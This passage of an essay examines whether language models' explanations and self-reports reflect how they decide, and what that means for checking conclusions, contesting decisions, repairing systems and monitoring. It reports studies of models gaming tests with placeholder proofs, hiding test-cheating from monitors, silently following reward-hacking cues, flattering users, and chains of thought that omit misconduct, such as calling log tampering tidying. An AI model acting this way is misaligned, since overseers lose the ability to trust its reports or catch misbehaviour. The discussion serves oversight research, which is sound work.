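The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The same kind of training also improved reports about weights that nobody had instilled. For 100 new characters, about whom the models had only their ordinary assumptions, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The decisions were all choices between two options with five listed attributes, so we don't know whether the training would help a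 model explain, say, why it deleted a file.

The reports also describe a tendency across many choices, so a model could describe its usual weights correctly and still be wrong about why it made one particular choice.

### A worked comparison

Researchers usually estimate the weights by logistic regression. If p is the probability that the model prefers condo A to condo B, they fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅.

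Each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, divided by that attribute's range, and each w is that attribute's weight. The fitted weights are roughly those that make the observed choices most probable. Researchers can then rescale them so that the largest is 100.

Here are some invented weights for Macbeth's condos, with a model's report and a guess based on what most people want:

| Attribute | Measured from choices | Reported by the model | Common-sense guess |
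|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | −10 | 50 |
| Natural light | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Quiet | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Walkability | −40 | −20 | 70 |

The measured weights average 20 and the reported weights average 30. Subtracting these averages leaves 80, −60, 40, 0 and −60 in the first column, and 40, −40, 50, 0 and −50 in the second. To get the correlation, we multiply the two numbers in each row, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the two columns' sums of squares multiplied together:

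r = 10,600 / √(15,200 × 8,200) ≈ 0.95.

The common-sense guess scores only 0.21. The model's report is excellent by this measure, but it ranks natural light first when floor area counted most. Suppose A and B differ only in that A is larger by half the range of floor areas and B is brighter by half the range of natural light. The measured weights favour A by 50 to 30, but the reported weights favour B by 40 to 35, so anyone relying on the report would predict the wrong choice.

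In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) looked for this kind of error in preferences that models already had. The models chose between two options with four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and named the attribute that had mattered most. Weights estimated from earlier choices predicted about 80% of new choices, but the models named the attribute that mattered most according to those weights only 61% of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes were close. The mismatch rate was 42% in the quarter of cases where they were closest and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

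Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one with the largest measured effect, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute with the largest measured effect changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The measured weights were therefore the better guide to what influenced the choice. Still, the models often seem to have named a real influence and overrated it, though some of those choices might have changed on a rerun even with no attribute removed.

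### Accurate reports that don't depend on the decision

A report can match the measured weights without depending on them. Morris and Plunkett (2025) raise this problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, for experiments including their own. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might separately teach a model to choose as Macbeth would and to describe what Macbeth likes. The description would be true, but it wouldn't come from anything the model uses to choose. They compare this with someone who has read about a common mental shortcut and correctly guesses that they are using it, without noticing it at work. Such knowledge may fail in unfamiliar situations.

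Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a sign of this difference inside models. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices by 100 characters and tested it during training. After 1,000 steps, its measured weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its measured weights at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The two versions chose almost equally well, so the earlier one erred mainly in its reports. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well but did not learn to report these preferences accurately.

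The researchers then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices for the same new character, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the training's effect.

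This is fairly strong evidence that accurate reports in this setting tend to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. The scores of the two groups overlap, so it can't show whether a single model's reports do. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from another source.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

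Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own minds, meaning they know their current mental states in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. It also describes a case where a model only seemed to have such access. After writing a sentence, the model could correctly report its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But a different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately.

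Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, made this comparison after training. They trained models to describe what activates an internal feature, to predict how an answer would change if researchers replaced some activations, and to predict how it would change without a hint. Here is how well three models predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour:

| Fully correct predictions about Qwen3-8B | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
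|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after the same training | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 5% | 9% |

The advantage may come more from similarity than from self-knowledge. In describing features of Llama-3.1-8B, two close relatives of that model did about as well as the model itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the describing model's activations are to those of the model it describes.

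A model can also predict the effect of removing a hint simply by answering the question without it. Plunkett and colleagues mention this possibility as a limitation of an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, in which models learned to predict their own outputs better than other models could. A model that simulates itself in this way may predict its answer correctly without being able to identify what caused it. Training models to explain the causes of their behaviour may also have narrow benefits, since *Would this change your answer?* reports no known case in which such training generalised to a completely new setting.

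Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the model may learn to describe how it used to behave. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while keeping its behaviour close to the original, though it still changed slightly. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. A memorised description would have matched the old behaviour, so this is good evidence that the explanations depended on the model's current behaviour.

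Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt to another. The changes that most affected the model's answer also tended to affect its explanation (a correlation of 0.89). When they trained a model without holding its behaviour steady, this correlation was only 0.53, and the model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, are much more pessimistic about models without special training. They asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions hardly correlated with their behaviour (0.04). When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave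 0.28. The average of what other models predicted about themselves gave a higher correlation, at 0.35. The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. For harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

These findings are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues. Their fine-tuning had just given the models something specific to report, random weights that no one could guess from how AI models usually behave. Another difference is that Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts rather than explanations of a decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations by asking other models to predict what the explaining model would do in related cases. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so they contained real information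 about how those models decide. But explanations could also mislead. In a dilemma about pedestrians, one model swerved after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, contrary to its explanation.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model also uses its hidden states to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues would require the model to represent its own states as states, as some computer programs can inspect a description of their own data. They accept that Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for guessing from the input, but note that the reports may still come from stored self-knowledge.

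In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey found that Claude models could sometimes detect when he injected a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues tried a version of this test on four other models and added prompts that pushed the model towards a concept without injecting it. The models often reported these prompts as injections, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than the injection itself.

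Detecting misreports does not require introspection in this strong sense. A report based on stored self-knowledge can be true, as long as that knowledge still matches how the model actually decides.

### What matching weights can't detect

Suppose researchers ran the three pharmacy assistants on hundreds of ordinary patient files in which the word "warfarin" appears only when the patient takes it. They then estimated how much warfarin and age counted towards each assistant's refusals. The misreporting assistant would have a large measured weight for age but report a large one for warfarin, so the comparison would reveal the misreport. The sound and deviant assistants would both have a large measured weight for warfarin, and if both reported that weight, both reports would be accurate.

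A weight measures how much a decision varies with a factor, and it can be the same whether the model understands why the factor matters or only reacts to a word. If the deviant assistant reports a weight of 95 for warfarin, the figure may be correct, but a pharmacist would be wrong to conclude that the assistant considered the risk of bleeding. Asking a model how heavily it "weighed" a factor encourages this mistake, because the word implies that the model considered it.

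Accurate weights also don't reveal the method. Both numbers in 36 + 59 count equally towards the sum whether or not Haiku carries the 1, so asking Haiku for their weights would not have exposed its false account of how it added them.

Plunkett and colleagues' random weights don't by themselves make the models' choices deviant. Davidson's cook needed only a want and a belief to have a reason for adding sage, and a model playing Macbeth can likewise count low ceilings in a condo's favour because Macbeth likes them. But the attribute lists always had the same form, so in the worked example a model might learn what "quiet" means for Macbeth, or only learn to prefer the option with the larger number next to that label. Either could produce a measured weight of 20.

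Testers could tell these apart by replacing "quiet" with "noise level", so that a larger number is worse. If the model's preference follows the meaning, the weight should then be about −20. To test whether the model considers how an attribute bears on the choice, they could add that Macbeth only wants the condo for storing furniture, which should make natural light count for very little. If the measured weight for natural light stayed at 60 and the model reported 60, the report would be accurate, but the model would still be giving too much weight to natural light.

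## What each failure means for relying on stated reasoning

Which failure hurts people depends on why they want a model's reasons. If a model gives natural light too much weight and reports that weight accurately, the report is good enough for predicting its choices among ordinary condos, but much less useful for deciding whether to take its advice.

### Checking a conclusion

Neither failure can invalidate a proof that a computer has checked, and computers have checked many of the proofs AI systems found in 2026. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, one of the systems Quanta Magazine mentions, relies on a proof-checking program called Lean. Someone states a theorem in Lean's formal language, the AI writes a proof in the same language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. The theorem would still be true even if the AI had guessed a step,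 or found it by the kind of mumbling that Kambhampati describes, and then given a false account of how it got there. OpenAI's model did not use Lean for its proof about unit distances, but mathematicians can check a written proof line by line without knowing how anyone found it.

Lean checks only the statement it is given, which may not be the one the user wanted. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model that was learning to translate mathematics into Lean. The model's chain of thought named the right inequality and a relevant lemma, but its code contained three copies of the trivial statement "True", each with a placeholder instead of a proof. The code passed the automatic check, and a second model that read only the chain of thought found nothing wrong. So a person still has to read the statement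 and look for placeholders, but can ignore the model's account of how it reached the proof.

Outside mathematics, a reader can rely on an argument by itself only if somebody is able to check it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had models look for security flaws in code. One model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of text in C, would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of a text. This is wrong, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Three OpenAI models, given the code and a reference answer, all accepted the argument, but two human experts rejected it. Of 34 incorrect analyses written by three models, the OpenAI judges marked only 4 as incorrect and called the rest correct or partly correct.

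Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. They grant that the explanation may still help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but warn that it could lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors. I think this differs from mathematics because no extra fact can undo a valid proof, while a diagnosis that fits four symptoms may be wrong because of a fifth. A model that settled on the diagnosis first may mention only the four. The doctor could then confirm every line of the explanation and still be misled, unless she also checked the patient's notes.

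### Predicting what the model will do next

For prediction, a misreport gives the reader the wrong factor. Deviant formation gives the right factor and the wrong rule. Suppose a pharmacist reads the assistant's sentence about warfarin, and from then on expects it to refuse the painkiller to patients who take warfarin and supply it to those who don't. From the invented results for the three pharmacy assistants, we can work out how often she would be right after each edit:

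| Correct predictions per 100 runs (invented) | Warfarin note removed | Meaning reversed, word kept | Meaning kept, word gone | Age lowered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and truly reported | 93 | 92 | 94 | 95 | 94 |
| Deviant, set off by the word | 90 | 5 | 12 | 96 | 51 |
| Sound but misreported, resting on age | 5 | 5 | 95 | 6 | 28 |

The misreport looks worse here, but the pharmacist would discover it sooner. She would know something was wrong the first time a 41-year-old on warfarin got the painkiller. With the deviant assistant, her predictions would be right nearly every time as long as "warfarin" appeared only in the files of patients who took it. Months of correct predictions would make her more confident, and she would then be wrong about a patient whose file said "stopped warfarin in March".

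*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures a chain's faithfulness by how much it helps another model predict answers to similar questions. This is sensible for someone who wants to predict answers, but the score depends on which similar questions are chosen. If those questions only added or removed warfarin, the deviant assistant would score about as well as the sound one.

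In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Peter Hase and Christopher Potts chose harder questions, keeping only those that the predicting model would itself have answered differently, so that it had to rely on the chain of thought. They then trained models to write chains that led to correct predictions. The training raised prediction accuracy by about 2 percentage points, whereas the same method raised the score for detecting planted cues by about 35. The two scores measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it seems much easier to teach a model to name a factor than to write down a rule that holds in new cases.

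### Contesting a decision

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. The bank refuses an applicant, and the model's explanation cites two missed credit card payments. She never missed any. The card company had confused her with another customer, and she sends the bank a letter confirming this. The bank corrects her file, either by deleting the entry or by adding a note that the missed payments were someone else's, and runs the model again.

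| How the model reached its first decision | After the bank deletes the entry | After the bank adds a note |
|---|---|---|
| It weighed the missed payments, and said so | Approves | Approves |
| It reacted to the words "missed payments" | Approves | Refuses, for the same stated reason |
| It weighed her short time in her job, but cited the missed payments | Refuses | Refuses |

The misreport leads her to contest the wrong reason. She proves that the stated reason is false, but the refusal stands because the model had actually based its decision on her four months in a new job. She may have had a good answer to that, such as a permanent contract, but she had no reason to mention it. If the real basis was something the bank forbids its staff to consider, such as her surname, the misreport also hides her best ground for complaint. The bank should be suspicious if the second refusal gives a new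 reason based on information that was already in the file.

Under deviant formation, she disputes the right entry, but her success depends on how a clerk words the correction. If the clerk deletes the entry, she gets the loan and everyone concludes that the appeal process works. But the model still refuses the next applicant, whose file says "no missed payments in ten years".

She would also lose if she accepted the facts but disputed their relevance. Suppose she did miss two payments, but only because she was in hospital, and she paid in full two weeks later. Her explanation concerns what the missed payments show, and Neta calls this sort of evidence side defeat. A model that reacts to the words cannot take it into account.

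Leaving out existing debts can also mislead her, if those debts were enough on their own for a refusal. To contest the decision properly, she needs to know everything that would have to change.

A human reviewer is a safeguard only if he decides the case afresh. A reviewer who only checks whether the explanation is reasonable would uphold the original refusal in all three versions, because missed payments are a reasonable ground for refusing.

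### Repairing a system

Many papers that rely on chains of thought use them to diagnose errors, and a misreport wastes engineers' time. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The car's written reasoning states that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe this will investigate why the system detected nothing, when it actually detected the cyclist and misclassified it. They need better reporting to find the fault.

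Training the deviant pharmacy assistant to report its reasons accurately would not fix its decisions. It could truthfully write "the word 'warfarin' triggered this refusal" and still give the painkiller to patients whose files say "Coumadin". Its developers would have to change how it decides, perhaps by training it on files that use brand names and on files that mention warfarin only to rule it out.

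One might hope that a single repair would do both jobs, and that a model which learns to acknowledge what influences it would also stop following the wrong influences. The most direct evidence is against this. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had silently followed a cue. They had Claude write chains of thought that openly attributed those answers to the cue, and trained Llama on them. They trained another copy to ignore cues. Then they put all the models through a second round of training that rewarded wrong answers suggested by cues. These are the results for cues that did not appear in the first round:

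| First round of training | Follows the cue before the rewards | Acknowledges it before the rewards | Acknowledges it after the rewards | Follows it silently after the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| To acknowledge cues | Slightly more than 10% | 43% | 94% | 6% |
| To ignore cues | 2.5% | 4% | 1% | 99% |

After the rewards, every model followed the cues more than 99% of the time. We can't attribute this to the acknowledgement training, because the rewards would have taught any model to follow the cues. It is fairer to compare the models before the rewards. At that stage, training models to acknowledge cues improved their reports but made their decisions slightly worse, while training them to ignore cues improved their decisions but made their reports worse.

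Hase and Potts say that a model may still rely on cues after their training. In one of their examples, training made GPT-OSS-120B's stated reasoning much more candid but did not improve its advice. A user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model noted her opinion but justified its "no" by calling the offence minor. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and it answered no.

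Some evidence points the other way. When Hase and Potts used changed questions instead of cues, the answers on two of four question sets became easier to predict even without the chain of thought, so the training must have changed the answers themselves.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, distinguish two things that can happen when training makes chains more informative. In "revelation", the model behaves as before but its chain now exposes what it is doing. In "replacement", both the chain and the behaviour change. Their training method has no built-in preference between the two. It samples several chains z for the same prompt x, and rewards each one according to how much more probable it makes the output o that followed it:

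reward = (1 / length of o) × [log P(o | x, z) − log(average of P(o | x, z) over all the sampled chains)].

If a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% on average across the chains, the reward is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. If the answer is equally likely after every chain, the reward is zero.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small coding model they had trained to cheat on tests and hide it from a monitor. The share of programs that cheated fell from 86% to 27%, and the share that really worked rose from 11% to 49%. The monitor caught 37% of the programs that still cheated, up from 1%. Most of the change was therefore replacement, with some revelation among the remaining cheats. Swapping chains between the old and new models showed that the improvement came mainly from the new chains. Given those chains, the old model would usually have written correct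 code too.

When a chain leads to the decision, changing what the model writes can change what it decides. But this reward doesn't specifically favour sound decisions. The deviant pharmacy assistant's sentence makes a refusal much more probable, so it would earn a good reward. After any repair, developers would have to test the reports and the decisions separately.

### Watching for misconduct

Companies also use chains of thought to catch models misbehaving. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the chain and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a monitor looks for something in particular. If a model writes "Let's hack" and then tampers with the tests it has to pass, a monitor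 can catch it even if the chain is wrong about why the model chose to cheat.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a chain of thought can be a valuable safety layer even if it doesn't completely represent the model's reasoning. In almost all of the tests in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chains of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The paper concludes that establishing faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes.

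I think a misreport seriously undermines monitoring when it replaces an objectionable reason with an innocent one, as does an omission that leaves the objectionable reason out. OpenAI's models were very hard to monitor in one such test, where the user's opinion could sway a moral judgement. Deviant formation matters less to a monitor that judges one run at a time. If the stated reason is true and sufficient, the monitor has nothing to catch in that run. The danger is that the model may state the same reason in a later run where it is false.

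A chain can also be faithful but useless to a monitor, for instance because the monitor can't follow it. In November 2026, Li and colleagues argued that evidence of a chain's faithfulness does not establish its usefulness to a monitor, or vice versa. Their logic seems sound, but their two case studies support it only weakly. In the study of security flaws, they removed an activation pattern linked with identifying vulnerabilities. This changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns, which is thin evidence that the chains were faithful. In the other study, a monitor correctly detected when a hint had changed the answer, although seven kinds of internal analysis could not isolate a compact mechanism. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the chain may have contributed nothing.

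An innocent-looking chain of thought is better evidence when the model needed to write it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to think out loud from the necessity of doing so. A change in training can remove the propensity, but the necessity is harder to get around because the model has to work through a long series of dependent steps in the text. The results in Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* fit this distinction. Across 11 models, the rate of silently following a hint was well above the baseline when the hint was simple, but close to it when using the hint required computation.

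If a model admits to misconduct in its chain of thought, that is evidence of misconduct whether or not the model needed to write it down. But a chain of thought that shows no misconduct is good evidence of innocence only if the misconduct would have required written reasoning. Even then, Korbak and colleagues note, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. It may also show the steps of a plan without its purpose. For example, a model that has to work out which log files record its actions will probably write that down, but it may describe the task as tidying up.

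Models may also stop needing written reasoning to solve complex problems. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that some newer designs aim to remove this need altogether. It proposes giving qualified outsiders enough access to a model's specifications to check whether the model still needs written reasoning for such problems.

### The case for looking only at outputs

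Someone could accept all this and still think it hardly matters in practice, because users need reliable outputs. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell illustrates this view with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the structure of proteins. Nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on, but they seem to work. Bubeck, of OpenAI, says it is more productive to talk about what models can do than about the reasons they can do it.

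The argument is stronger than it may sound. A pharmacy can compare thousands of its assistant's refusals with the judgements of experienced pharmacists, while every method of finding the basis for a decision is expensive, is incomplete or may disturb what it measures. We also trust people with good records even when they explain their choices poorly. And if the sound and deviant assistants gave the same answer in every case that came up, the difference between them would never harm a patient.

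I think this argument succeeds when someone checks every output before using it, as with a formal proof. In most other uses, people test a sample of outputs and trust the rest. Suppose an improved version of the deviant assistant, still set off by the word "warfarin", makes no mistakes on 1,000 ordinary files. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when p is above about 0.3%. So the pharmacy can be fairly confident that the error rate is under 0.3%, but only for files like the ones it tested. If the pharmacy then takes over a branch whose files say "Coumadin", the deviant assistant will start handing out the painkiller to the patients it most endangers, while a sound assistant with the same test record would not.

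The pharmacy should have tested brand names, as someone who favors judging systems by their outputs could reply, and reversing the meaning of the note is also a test of outputs. But there are endless ways to vary a file, and a tester would think of these variations only after wondering what the assistant was reacting to. We need some idea of the basis for its decisions to judge which untested cases resemble the tested ones. Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust these systems beyond the domains where they can verify the results. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

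A sound basis is no guarantee, of course, since the assistant may have learned the wrong drug interactions.

Explanations are also outputs, and people act on them. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan and blames a record that played no part in the decision. If she spends a month correcting that record, she has relied on an unreliable output, however accurate the bank's lending decisions are on average.
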